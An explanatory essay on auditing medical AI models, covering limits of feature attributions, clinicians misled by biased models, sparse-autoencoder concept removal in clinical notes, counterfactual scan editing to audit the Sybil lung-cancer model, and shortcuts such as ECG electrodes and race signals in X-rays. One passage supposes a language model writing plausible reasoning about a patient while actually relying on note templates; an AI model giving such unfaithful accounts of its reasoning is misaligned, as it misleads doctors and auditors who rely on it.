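Lowering the marker from 8 to 5 would leave the predicted risk unchanged in the flat model, cut it by 6 points in the U-shaped one and raise it by 6 points in the hump-shaped one. Only the flat model ignores the marker, but the attribution is zero in all three, so a zero attribution does not show that a model ignores the marker.

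Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their result covers every method that is complete and also linear, which means that when a model merely adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would have had on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. In a class of models as flexible as neural networks, one can choose any behaviour near the patient and any attribution, and some model will have both. Now suppose that an auditor uses the attribution to decide whether a model reacts to some feature. Let sensitivity be her chance of saying yes when it does, and specificity her chance of saying no when it doesn't, both measured on the least favourable model. Then

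sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss also gives a sum of 1, so with no further assumptions about the model she can't be sure of doing better than a coin.

Training could tend to produce models on which attributions work, in which case a theorem about the least favourable model might not matter much in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output depended on the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing on both questions. Plain gradients and two other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because the tests treated each pixel as a feature and radiologists don't ask about single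 pixels. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that ordinary attributions fail even on very simple functions when features are correlated, and proposes attributions for groups of features instead.

Researchers do draw conclusions that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival comparison. SHAP does correctly divide the gap between a patient's score and the baseline among the features, but an auditor rarely needs to know that. If she wants to know what happens when a feature changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing it and running the model again, many times if necessary.

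### Doctors and faulty models

Some regulatory guidance has assumed that even an imperfect explanation can help a doctor notice when a model is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

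Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their unaided baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not undo the loss. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

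These were written cases, and clinicians might examine a real patient more carefully, though they might also have less time. A heat map gives a location, but the doctor still has to work out why that location would affect the model's output and whether it matters for the diagnosis.

Heat maps don't seem to add much when the model is good, either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with a heat map as well. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. In another study in the review, 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM heat maps high ratings for trust and clarity. Those ratings are not reassuring given Jabbour's result, since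 clinicians who trust an explanation may be less likely to question the prediction. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review from 2025, found that clinicians' performance depended most consistently on whether the AI was right and on their prior attitude to AI.

An auditor has more time than a doctor on a ward, so if a heat map highlights something like the ECG electrodes in Sybil's scans, she can test whether the model depends on it.

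### Concepts inside the network

Heat maps show which parts of the input a model is sensitive to, but the same pixels or words can matter for many reasons. An auditor who has the weights can look at the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Reading them directly rarely works, because a single number usually helps represent several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates these activations, h, into a longer list, z, with very few non-zero entries. Its encoder computes z from h, and its decoder assigns every entry of z a fixed direction (a list of numbers as long as h). The decoder multiplies each direction by its entry and adds up the results to get a reconstruction of h. Training adjusts both parts to make the reconstruction as close to h as possible. In one common version, the encoder keeps only the largest few entries and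 sets the rest to zero. Because so few entries are available for each word, the reconstruction is closer when each entry specialises, so one might become active at mentions of kidney failure and another at section headings. Training doesn't label the entries, so somebody has to read the passages where an entry is most active and decide what they have in common.

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, applied this to models that read the notes doctors write when a patient leaves hospital after intensive care. The models predict whether the patient will die within 30 days. Such models can pick up shortcuts from templates, separators and stock phrases, which reflect how a hospital writes its notes more than how ill the patient is. Mu and Chen trained sparse autoencoders on 200,000 notes. Each autoencoder had 8,192 entries, with 64 active for each token (a word or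 part of a word). They then gave a commercial language model the ten passages that activated each entry most strongly. The model described the concept, labelled it as related or unrelated to mortality, and for diagnoses chose a standard code from a list of real ones, which prevented it from inventing codes. They ran this procedure three times and marked an entry for removal only if every run classified it as a formatting or anonymisation artefact unrelated to mortality.

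They removed those entries by subtraction. If wⱼ is the decoder's direction for entry j, the later layers receive

h̃ = h − Σ zⱼwⱼ

where the sum covers only the unwanted entries. Mu and Chen then trained the later layers on these altered activations, so those layers had to find the answer without the artefacts that had been removed.

To trace the evidence for each patient's prediction afterwards, Mu and Chen multiply an entry's activation by the slope of the output in that entry's direction and add up the results over the whole note. The total estimates how much removing the concept would change the output. This is another attribution method, so the earlier worries apply, but the researchers compared its estimates with the effects of actually removing concepts. On 30 notes, the two rankings of concepts agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.976. Palliative care, a flare-up of chronic lung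 disease and cancer that had spread were among the concepts that raised the predicted risk most, while walking independently lowered it.

The data covered 49,832 admissions, and in about 1,830 of them the patient died within 30 days. The table gives AUCs for two existing medical language models, with the autoencoder attached at two layers. The last column has two figures because Mu and Chen tried two main types of autoencoder.

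| Model and layer | Ordinary training | Artefacts deleted from the text | Concepts suppressed inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 and 0.842 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 and 0.838 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 and 0.853 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 and 0.864 |

Suppression raised ClinicalBERT's AUC in every comparison. It lowered the AUC in three of four comparisons for Clinical-Longformer, which can read much longer notes and was already the better model. The changes were small in both directions, which suggests that suppression does little harm to accuracy. Calibration error fell in seven of the eight comparisons. But even the best version's predictions were off by about 13 percentage points on average, which is a lot when fewer than 4 patients in 100 die.

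The main purpose of removing artefacts is to make a model work in other hospitals, but Mu and Chen did not test that. All their notes come from one institution, where the local templates may still predict death well. They acknowledge this, and also that no clinician checked the concept labels or the evidence trail. Three runs of the same language model can all give the same wrong answer. The subtraction also leaves in place any part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. This preserves medical information that the autoencoder missed, but an artefact could also remain there without appearing in the evidence trail.

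An auditor would also have reason to question some of the published concepts. One of the strongest influences towards survival was "discharge mentions", which looks more like a habit of writing than a fact about health. Palliative care is a medical concept, but it appears in a note because a doctor has already decided that the patient is seriously ill. Similarly, some of the Epic sepsis model's apparent accuracy came from clinicians' own suspicions. A readable trail makes such problems easier to find if someone with medical training reads it.

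### A model's written reasoning

Language models can also explain their answers in ordinary prose, which people can read without special training or access to the weights. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks et al., 2026) tested whether these explanations help doctors. The study gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. Some radiologists worked alone. Others got a diagnosis from GPT-4 (an old model by 2026) with little or no explanation, as a list of five possibilities, or at the end of a step-by-step argument.

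Radiologists who saw the model's written reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone (95 per cent interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also right 7.2 points more often than those who saw only its diagnosis, though the interval for that difference starts at 0.3. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's mistakes.

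The researchers' own figures, however, show that the full argument did not make radiologists any better at rejecting bad advice. When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the full argument adopted the diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time, compared with 30.6 per cent for those who got the standard output. The gain more likely came from cases where GPT-4 was right and its argument persuaded them to agree. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, in 16 cases out of 20 compared with 15. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all the formats were right or all were wrong, the advantage of the written argument disappeared. Radiologists were worst at rejecting bad advice when it came as a list of possibilities, adopting the wrong first suggestion 80 per cent of the time when the explanation was wrong too.

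An auditor also needs to know whether the text describes how the model reached its answer. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so reasoning written before the answer can influence it. That makes such reasoning more likely to explain the answer than a justification added afterwards. But the calculation behind each token takes place in activations that the text need not describe. A model could respond to a template in the notes, as Mu and Chen feared, and still write a paragraph about the patient's kidneys. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* says that written rationales, like heat maps, can make a system seem more interpretable than it is. An auditor should treat written reasoning as evidence that may be wrong and look for other evidence that could contradict it.

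### Whether medicine needs explanations

People who would accept an opaque model solely because tests show it helps patients point to drugs such as aspirin and lithium, which doctors prescribed for decades without knowing why they worked. They also note that plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials proved them wrong. Researchers had reasons to expect that high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but those who took them in a large trial got more cancer and died more often. On this view, a hospital should ask whether an opaque model has been shown to work for a specific task, and choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it will lead to more deaths.

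Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, turn a similar view into a procedure. A hospital assesses whether there is a reasonable scientific case for the system, what could go wrong, and how the likely harms compare with the benefits. A low-risk system can go into ordinary use with monitoring, while a high-risk one counts as experimental and needs ethical approval and rigorous clinical evidence. They add that large language models may have no readable alternative, so a rule requiring one would effectively ban them.

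The comparison with drugs assumes that AI devices are tested in trials. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, pointed out that most AI devices had reached the American market by showing that they were equivalent to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. Mangalam and Kiyono (2026), in *Stop comparing spells*, cite more recent analyses showing that many devices were cleared based on old data from a single site. This is a good objection to current practice, and people who think tested benefit is enough have the most reason to raise it.

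Mangalam and Kiyono also object to the principle. They argue that a validation study measures average performance, whereas a doctor has to decide about one patient. If a sepsis model flags someone who looks well, the doctor needs to know whether it detected an early change in the vital signs or merely a medication list that resembles those of septic patients. They add that when an opaque model stops working in a new population, nobody knows what to repair. The argument about averages would also count against prescribing any drug, since doctors rely on average results for that too. The argument about repair is better, because a hospital that understands why a model failed can fix it or restrict its use, while one that only knows the failure rate has to start again.

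Babic and colleagues think that the usual remedy, using a second algorithm to give a simpler account of what an opaque model did, makes things worse. They call models explained this way "explainable", as distinct from "interpretable" models, whose rules people can read directly. The second algorithm can't match the first perfectly, because if it did, one could use it instead. Its explanations will therefore sometimes be wrong, and the doctor can't tell when. Changing a few pixels in a scan may also produce a very different explanation. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding" and would rather have regulators insist on clinical trials.

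The Jabbour experiment, published two years later, supports Babic and colleagues' argument about doctors at work. The argument is weaker against an auditor's use of the same tools, because an approximate explanation does little harm if she tests it before believing it. Babic and colleagues accept that researchers may find such explanations useful as hypotheses. The argument also doesn't fully apply to Mu and Chen's subtraction, which changes the opaque model itself instead of describing it from outside.

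Rudin agrees that after-the-fact explanations mislead, but her solution is to use a readable model from the start. This is clearly right when a readable model is just as accurate, as with her rules for predicting rearrest. Babic and colleagues disagree with her about how often that happens, and expect a real loss of accuracy with images and genetic sequences. They would still accept a less accurate model for some decisions, such as who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, because patients competing for treatment are owed a procedure that everyone can inspect.

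Mangalam and Kiyono address the hardest case for Rudin's side by imagining a readable model that catches 75 per cent of impending cardiac arrests and an opaque one that catches 85 per cent. In a hospital with 1,000 arrests, the opaque model would give warning of 100 more. They reply that such gaps often exist because nobody has put enough work into the readable model, and they mention a pneumonia project where the readable version caught up. But elsewhere they describe that project as accepting a loss of performance, so it is weak support for their reply. A better readable model in a few years also wouldn't help this year's patients. A more useful reply would have been that the example gives no false-alarm rates, and the opaque model may catch more arrests only because it raises more alarms.

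A readable method also helps only if people read it. Mangalam and Kiyono's own example is the QTc, a measurement from the heart's electrical trace that is corrected for heart rate. Any medical student could follow the several correction formulas, but their results can differ enough to change whether a patient should stop taking a drug. Many doctors accept the machine's number without knowing which formula produced it.

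Mangalam and Kiyono allow opaque models where serious attempts at a readable one have failed and the gain is substantial, as long as people keep probing how the model behaves. They would have doctors ask, for example, whether a sepsis score would change if the patient's lactate were lower. Babic and colleagues similarly propose letting users request the model's output for altered inputs, and neither proposal requires an explanation from the network.

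## Changing the input to see what the model relies on

An auditor can change one value in a table of blood results and rerun the model in seconds. Editing a CT scan is harder because she has to replace any nodule she removes with something else. If she paints the area black, the image will be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may change because of the black patch, whether or not the model relied on the nodule.

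Hoq, Larson-Prior and Prior (2025) ran into this problem in *Virtual-Eyes* when they cut the neck and abdomen out of lung scans. Of 153 test patients, 36 had cancer. Sybil detected 26 of the cancers in the whole scans but only 20 in the trimmed ones, and its AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.84. They suspect that Sybil uses context outside the lungs. But Sybil was trained on whole scans, so it might also do worse on any scan that stops abruptly at the bottom of the lungs.

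In their audit of Sybil, Sobieski and colleagues tried to avoid this by making altered scans that still look like real ones.

### Taking nodules out

The auditors began by training a second network to fill gaps in CT scans. The network is a diffusion model, which builds an image in many small steps. To train it, they took small cubes from the National Lung Screening Trial scans, hid random blobs covering up to 40 per cent of each cube, and had it restore what was missing. They never taught it what a nodule is, but a nodule rarely takes up more than 0.1 per cent of the lung, so when they erase one, the network will most likely fill the gap with healthy tissue. Everything outside the gap stays unchanged.

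The auditors then make a version of the scan for every combination of nodules present and absent. Three nodules give eight versions, and N nodules give 2ᴺ. The filling network only has to run once per nodule, because the auditors can paste the original nodules back in. They run Sybil on every version and fit this formula to the scores:

score ≈ μ + Σ φᵢnᵢ + Σ φᵢⱼnᵢnⱼ

Here nᵢ is 1 if nodule i is present and 0 if it is gone. The background term μ is the score of the scan with no nodules, φᵢ is the effect of nodule i alone, and φᵢⱼ is the joint effect of nodules i and j beyond their separate effects. The score is in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a risk p. The auditors find the coefficients with an extension of Shapley values.

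With two nodules, simple subtraction is enough. The scores in this example are invented.

| Nodules left in the scan | Log-odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| A only | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| B only | −3.5 | 2.9% |
| A and B | −1.6 | 16.8% |

The background contributes −4.0 to the score. Nodule A adds 1.5 and nodule B adds 0.5, which would bring the score to −2.0 if they acted separately. The actual score is −1.6, so the interaction between the nodules adds another 0.4. Removing both nodules lowers the risk from 16.8 to 1.8 per cent, so they account for about 89 per cent of it. Sobieski and colleagues call this share the relative nodule contribution.

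A feature that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds does not add a fixed number of percentage points to the risk. Adding 1.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 4.5, so the same nodule can add more percentage points for a patient whose background risk is already high.

### Putting nodules in

Removing nodules only shows how Sybil treats a patient's existing nodules in their existing positions. To study position separately, the auditors cut a nodule out of one patient's scan and paste it into another's. Pasting alone leaves a visible seam, so they add some noise to the pasted area and use the filling network to remove it, which blends the nodule into its surroundings. Too little noise leaves the seam, while too much turns the nodule into a different one. The change in Sybil's log-odds is the effect of that nodule at that position.

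The researchers inserted one malignant nodule at more than 5,000 positions in a single patient's scan. In the larger experiment, they paired 20 nodules with 12 scans and used about 900 positions for each pair.

### Whether the edited scans are good enough

Two radiologists tried to tell apart 40 cubes of lung, half real and half with a synthetic filling. They were right 57 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and they tended to call the cubes real. This is encouraging, but even if both radiologists judged every cube, 80 answers are too few to rule out a true accuracy of about two thirds. The radiologists also compared 110 pairs of original and inserted nodules, across eleven amounts of noise, to choose the best amount.

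A bigger worry is that Sybil may detect things that radiologists don't. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that the shape or texture of an edited patch can let a classifier infer what used to be there. It faults earlier medical studies for lacking matched edits elsewhere in the same image, edits around the lesion's boundary, a second editing tool, and blinded checks by doctors that all signs of the disease are gone.

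Sobieski and colleagues did some of this. They replaced random patches of lung, away from the nodules and the areas Sybil attended to most, and the score barely changed. This is the best evidence in the audit against artefacts, because a network that reacted to tissue merely because it was synthetic should have reacted there too. They also ran the filling five times with different random noise and got nearly the same nodule effects each time. Cruder fillings, such as a uniform patch of average brightness, gave far more variable results. But repeating a procedure can't expose a flaw that it produces every time, and the auditors did not try the main analysis with another generative model.

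A realistic filling may still be wrong for this patient. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that with a generative editor, it can be hard to separate the classifier's behaviour from the editor's assumptions about what an image should look like. For example, if the filling network replaced a nodule in a lung damaged by smoking with clean tissue, it would also remove some of the damage, and the audit would attribute the effect of both changes to the nodule.

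The auditors could also make the opposite error and count part of a nodule as background. For LUNA25, the larger of the two datasets in the audit, they had only each nodule's position, so they erased a sphere around it. The tip of a spiky nodule could extend beyond that sphere and remain in the image given to Sybil.

### What moved Sybil's score

The sum of background and nodule effects matched Sybil's score in most scans, and the pairwise terms accounted for nearly all the exceptions. Most of the remaining exceptions were scans with unusually large nodules, which the filling network replaced poorly.

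This is weaker support for additivity than it seems. If a scan has one nodule, there are two scores and two coefficients, so the formula fits perfectly whatever the network does. With two nodules, it also fits perfectly once it includes the pairwise term. LUNA25 has 6,163 labelled nodules in 4,069 scans, so if every scan has at least one, nearly half of them must have exactly one. Only the scans with three or more nodules test the full formula, so a fair summary would report them separately.

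In the insertion experiment, Sybil responded more strongly to nodules in the upper lobes, and this effect did not differ detectably between patients. Its response was similar for nodules in the left and right lungs. But all the insertions were made in only 12 scans, so despite the huge number of samples, the experiment provides little evidence about how much patients vary.

Malignant nodules raised the score less when the auditors placed them near the pleura, the membrane around the lung, but benign nodules did not show this effect. Distance from the pleura explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in the effect of malignant nodules, or over 45 per cent when the analysis let the trend differ between nodules. The removal experiments showed the same pattern. Sybil badly underestimated the risk of one patient with cancer, whose two nodules were both close to the pleura and together accounted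 for only 11 per cent of the predicted risk. In another patient, Sybil ignored a malignant nodule at the pleura in scans from consecutive years.

If this finding holds up, it is probably the most serious fault in the audit, because adenocarcinoma, the most common lung cancer, usually starts in the outer part of the lung. Sobieski and colleagues suspect the cause is zero-padding, which surrounds an image with zeros so that the network can process its borders. Zero-padding can weaken signals near those borders. They did not test this, and the edge of the lung is some way inside the edge of the image, so the explanation needs more support.

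A careful radiologist might have made some of the same errors as Sybil. One patient without cancer had five nodules, which together accounted for 60 per cent of the high risk Sybil predicted. Nearly all of that came from a large, dense nodule in the upper right lung, which did look suspicious. In another false alarm, Sybil's prediction relied mainly on a nodule that could have been an invasive cancer or pneumonia. That was also reasonable, but in later scans of the same patient the prediction relied on a different nodule and gave the first little weight.

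The cancer patient whose nodules contributed almost nothing correctly received a high score, but that score is harder to defend. Each of her nodules alone lowered the score, as if it were evidence against cancer, and the interaction between them cancelled this out. She wasn't the only patient whose nodules contributed so little. Among LUNA25 patients with confirmed cancer, the relative nodule contributions formed two clusters, one of them near zero.

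Sybil's developers intended it to use more than nodules. Florian Fintelmann, a radiologist who helped to develop it, says in CHEST Physician's *AI tools like Sybil poised to improve lung cancer screening, risk prediction* that tools centred on nodules may miss useful information elsewhere in the scan. A six-year forecast also has to cover cancers that have not yet formed. Emphysema is a legitimate reason for a high background score, and the audit found signs that this score rises with age, perhaps because Sybil picks up bone density. A low nodule contribution can therefore be acceptable, but it is a fault when the patient has a visibly malignant nodule and a doctor takes the high score as confirmation that the nodule is dangerous.

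Reliance on objects outside the body can't be defended this way. In the benign case where two ECG electrodes supplied half of the predicted risk, the auditors replaced the electrodes with the filling network's prediction for that area. They did the same in another patient's scan with what looked like metal hospital gown snaps, caught between the patient and the scanner table, and found that these had raised the score. In the same scan, the chin lowered the score, possibly because Sybil processed it as a large benign lump. Other scores depended on a goitre (an enlarged thyroid gland in the neck) or a metal object behind the patient's back.

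### From a score to a patient

These experiments avoid confounding because the auditor compares a patient's scan with an altered copy of the same scan. If the edit changed only what she meant to change, it caused any difference in the score.

An auditor who finds that electrodes raise a model's risk scores has not shown how often this matters. Suppose that a clinic orders further tests at a predicted risk of 5 per cent (an invented threshold). If electrodes double a patient's predicted risk from 4 to 8 per cent, she gets tests she would otherwise have avoided, but doubling it from 1 to 2 per cent changes nothing for her. To estimate how often electrodes lead to different decisions, the auditor could find every scan with electrodes in a representative sample, remove them, and count how many patients cross the threshold. Sobieski and colleagues report no such count. Even a patient who crosses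 the threshold may get the same care, because the radiologist may have disregarded the score.

A few cases are too few to support Sobieski and colleagues' claim that faults like the one with the electrodes make deployment unacceptable, but they are a good reason to do the count before anyone relies on the model. A developer could erase everything outside the body before scoring, but the altered system would need new accuracy tests, because Hoq and colleagues' result suggests that Sybil may perform worse on edited scans.

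CHEST Physician reports that 25 hospitals in 11 countries have deployed Sybil, but it also calls Sybil a research tool still, with two prospective trials planned. Its effect on care so far is therefore unclear. The developers do not appear to have replied to the audit in print, and no other group seems to have repeated it. An independent team could start by retesting the weaker response near the pleura with a different filling network.

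### Choosing what to change

According to Sobieski and colleagues, their method needs only inputs and outputs, so auditors could also apply it to commercial models whose weights are secret. This is true of the nodule experiments. Those experiments used Sybil's base risk, from which the model builds its forecasts for later years, but an outsider could have used one of the yearly risks that Sybil normally reports, because they correlate with the base risk at about 0.9 or higher. The outsider would still need the vendor's permission to run the model about 200,000 times, as well as a filling network. Training the one used in the audit took about 1,600 hours of computing on A100 data-centre chips.

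The electrodes are different because the auditors used white-box access to identify them as a possible problem. They chose which regions to replace by looking at Sybil's attention maps, internal weightings that show which parts of the scan count most in one branch of the network. An outsider without those maps would have had to think of electrodes herself or replace one region after another until the score changed. The maps alone would have proved little, for the same reasons as other heat maps, but they were a good guide to what to test. Once the auditors suspected the electrodes, black-box access was enough to confirm the fault.

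Auditors with less money may not need to train their own network to edit images. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) describes using a general image editor to remove side markers and labels from chest X-rays, and to add a small calcified granuloma, a harmless scar, to normal ones. In a test on photographs of the retina, added shadows lowered a model's AUC only from 0.994 to 0.992, but they lowered another measure, which depends on how many of the flagged cases are real, from 0.928 to 0.888. A general editor may also alter parts of the image that the auditor wanted to keep, so she would have to check for that.

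Scanner settings affect the whole image, so an auditor can't test their effect by replacing one region, but can vary them without inventing any anatomy. *Exploring the impact of acquisition and reconstruction parameters* (2024) used the raw data of 169 scans to test Sybil under a range of settings. Sybil's developers compared its results on matched pairs of image series in *Significance of Image Reconstruction Parameters for Future Lung Cancer Risk Prediction*.

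Age is harder to test this way because its signs are spread through the bones, blood vessels and lungs. Nobody can edit a scan to make the patient look twenty years younger and be sure that nothing else has changed. Sobieski and colleagues could only report that older patients tended to have higher background scores, which is the kind of correlation their method was designed to replace.

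## Finding out what lies behind a surprising result

An auditor who edits a scan can show that ECG electrodes raise Sybil's score, but she still has to find out why the network learned to respond to them. She also has to look for the cause when a model does far better than doctors thought possible, or much worse in a new hospital than in the old one. The same fault can produce both surprises. For example, a network that recognises a hospital's portable X-ray machine may do very well in that hospital and poorly in the next.

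A surprising result has five likely causes. The network may have found a real signal that doctors don't know about, or it may rely on a shortcut. The answer may have leaked into the inputs. The label may measure something other than what the developer wanted to predict. Or past treatment may have changed the outcomes in the training data, so that dangerous conditions look safe. Accuracy on held-out data can't distinguish between these causes, because held-out patients come from the same wards, with the same machines, labels and treatments.

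### Sex and heart disease in photographs of the eye

*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes networks trained on photographs of the retina (the back of the eye) from 284,335 patients. The networks estimated a person's age to within about 3.3 years on average and told men from women with an AUC of 0.97. Researchers had not previously thought that retinal photographs contained this information.

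A shortcut is an unlikely explanation for the result on sex. The photographs came from a British research study and from American clinics that screen people with diabetes, and the AUC was 0.97 for both. About 45 per cent of the British patients and 39 per cent of the American ones were men, so recognising the source could hardly have helped the network predict sex. However, the test patients came from the same two sources as the training patients, so this evidence is weaker than external validation.

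It is still unclear what the network detects. Ophthalmologists reviewed 100 heat maps for the prediction of sex and found that 78 highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, but 71 highlighted blood vessels and 50 highlighted nothing specific. Poplin and colleagues also made the maps with a smaller network than the one that scored 0.97.

The heart result was less of a discovery. From the photograph alone, a network predicted heart attacks and similar events over the next five years with an AUC of 0.70, close to the 0.72 of SCORE, a standard European risk calculator. Age alone gave 0.66. Since the networks could also estimate sex, blood pressure and smoking from the photograph, the prediction may rely on little else. To check, one can add the network's score to the known risk factors and see whether the prediction improves. Adding it to SCORE left the AUC at 0.72, and adding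 it to age, sex, blood pressure, body-mass index and smoking raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.73. The confidence intervals were wide because the test group had few events (the preprint gives both 105 and 150).

So the photograph seems to contain mostly information that doctors could get in other ways, but it could still be useful when they haven't. Poplin and colleagues mention an American registry in which fewer than 30 per cent of patients had all the data needed for a ten-year risk score, usually because nobody had measured their cholesterol.

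Later work supports part of this reading. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues trained networks on retinal images from 3,000 Qataris to study how far predictions of other risk factors depend on age and sex, and found that both affect them (*Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, 2020). *Prediction of cardiovascular markers and diseases using retinal fundus images* reviews 24 studies published between 2018 and 2023. Only 21 per cent validated their models externally. Four compared the results with common clinical risk scores in patients followed over time, and three of those reported an improvement, so the images may still contain a small additional signal.

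### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms, and the networks also worked on data from other hospitals.

Gichoya and colleagues then tested rival explanations one at a time, as an auditor should with any result like this, but they did not find a mechanism. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached 0.61 at most. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. After the team removed the information about bone density, the AUC for identifying Black patients in one dataset was still 0.96. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single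 type of machine also predicted race, and one ninth of the image was usually enough.

Researchers have since found part of the explanation. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the information about race lies in shades of grey rather than in anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite them for the finding that a network can identify race from only a count of how many pixels have each shade. They also cite evidence that how staff position the patient for the X-ray contributes a good deal. Staff could position patients differently even within one hospital, so this evidence is compatible with the single-hospital result.

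*RadDiff* (2026) goes further and attributes the ability largely to non-biological confounders, but its evidence doesn't quite support that. It compared X-rays that a classifier had confidently labelled White with those it had confidently labelled Asian, and the classifier may not have relied on the differences the paper found.

For an auditor, it matters more whether a network trained to diagnose disease uses race at all. To find out how much information about race such a network retains, Sutariya and Petersen froze its main layers and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.64 on X-rays from the same source and 0.62 on X-rays from another, far below the figures for networks trained from the start to predict race. They cite earlier work in which diagnostic networks retained about as much racial information as a network trained on everyday photographs, which suggests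 that training on disease had added little.

Sutariya and Petersen also tried to remove the racial information from the X-rays. Cropping each image to a box around the lungs lowered the race AUC at the second source from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs lowered the race AUC to 0.57, but the diagnostic AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.70. They recommend cropping to reduce the risk of bias, and it seems harmless, but there is little evidence that it makes diagnosis fairer. At the second source, the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups was 0.078 with the original images, 0.068 with cropping and 0.079 with blacking out. At the first source, cropping made the difference slightly larger. Blacking out removed the most racial information but left the difference almost unchanged, so the network's ability to recognise race probably isn't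 the main cause, and an auditor worried about unequal accuracy should measure it directly.

### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

Doctors usually grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which is decades old and predicts pain badly. Some people graded 0 are in severe pain, and some graded 4 have none. Black patients in America report more pain than other patients with the same grade, and researchers had mostly attributed the difference to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

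*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses a network designed to reduce this kind of disparity. Its developers trained it to predict patients' reported pain instead of radiologists' grades of their X-rays. On average, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologist's grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same network score. The network's score apparently reflected damage that the grade leaves out.

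The network might instead have recognised Black patients and predicted more pain for them, a concern raised by the X-ray results on race. The developers therefore tested it within racial and income groups, where it still predicted pain better than the grade did. They also found no sign that it depended on one recruitment site. When they retrained it without Black patients, it explained less of the gap. These are good tests, and together they make a real signal the best explanation, although the developers couldn't say which features of the knee make up that signal.

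A second group has found a similar signal. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, trained networks on about 53,000 images of single knees. These explained 14 per cent of the variation in pain, compared with 16 per cent for the earlier network. Of 710 knees that were painful despite a grade of 0, their network identified 56 per cent. But this is not an independent replication, because both groups used data from the same study, the Osteoarthritis Initiative, and any oddity in those X-rays or pain reports would affect both.

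Hill and colleagues also argue that the share of pain a network can predict from a knee X-ray is a lower bound on the share caused by the knee's structure. That would follow only if the X-ray showed nothing but structure. It might also reveal something about the patient's age or weight, which the network could use to predict pain.

### Shortcuts, and how to rank them

A shortcut arises when training data contain a feature that happens to correlate with the label and is easier to detect than the disease. Using either feature reduces the network's training error, so training does not favor the medical one. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* reports that Zech and colleagues found networks that predicted pneumonia by learning where each X-ray came from, and that models for COVID-19 had done something similar.

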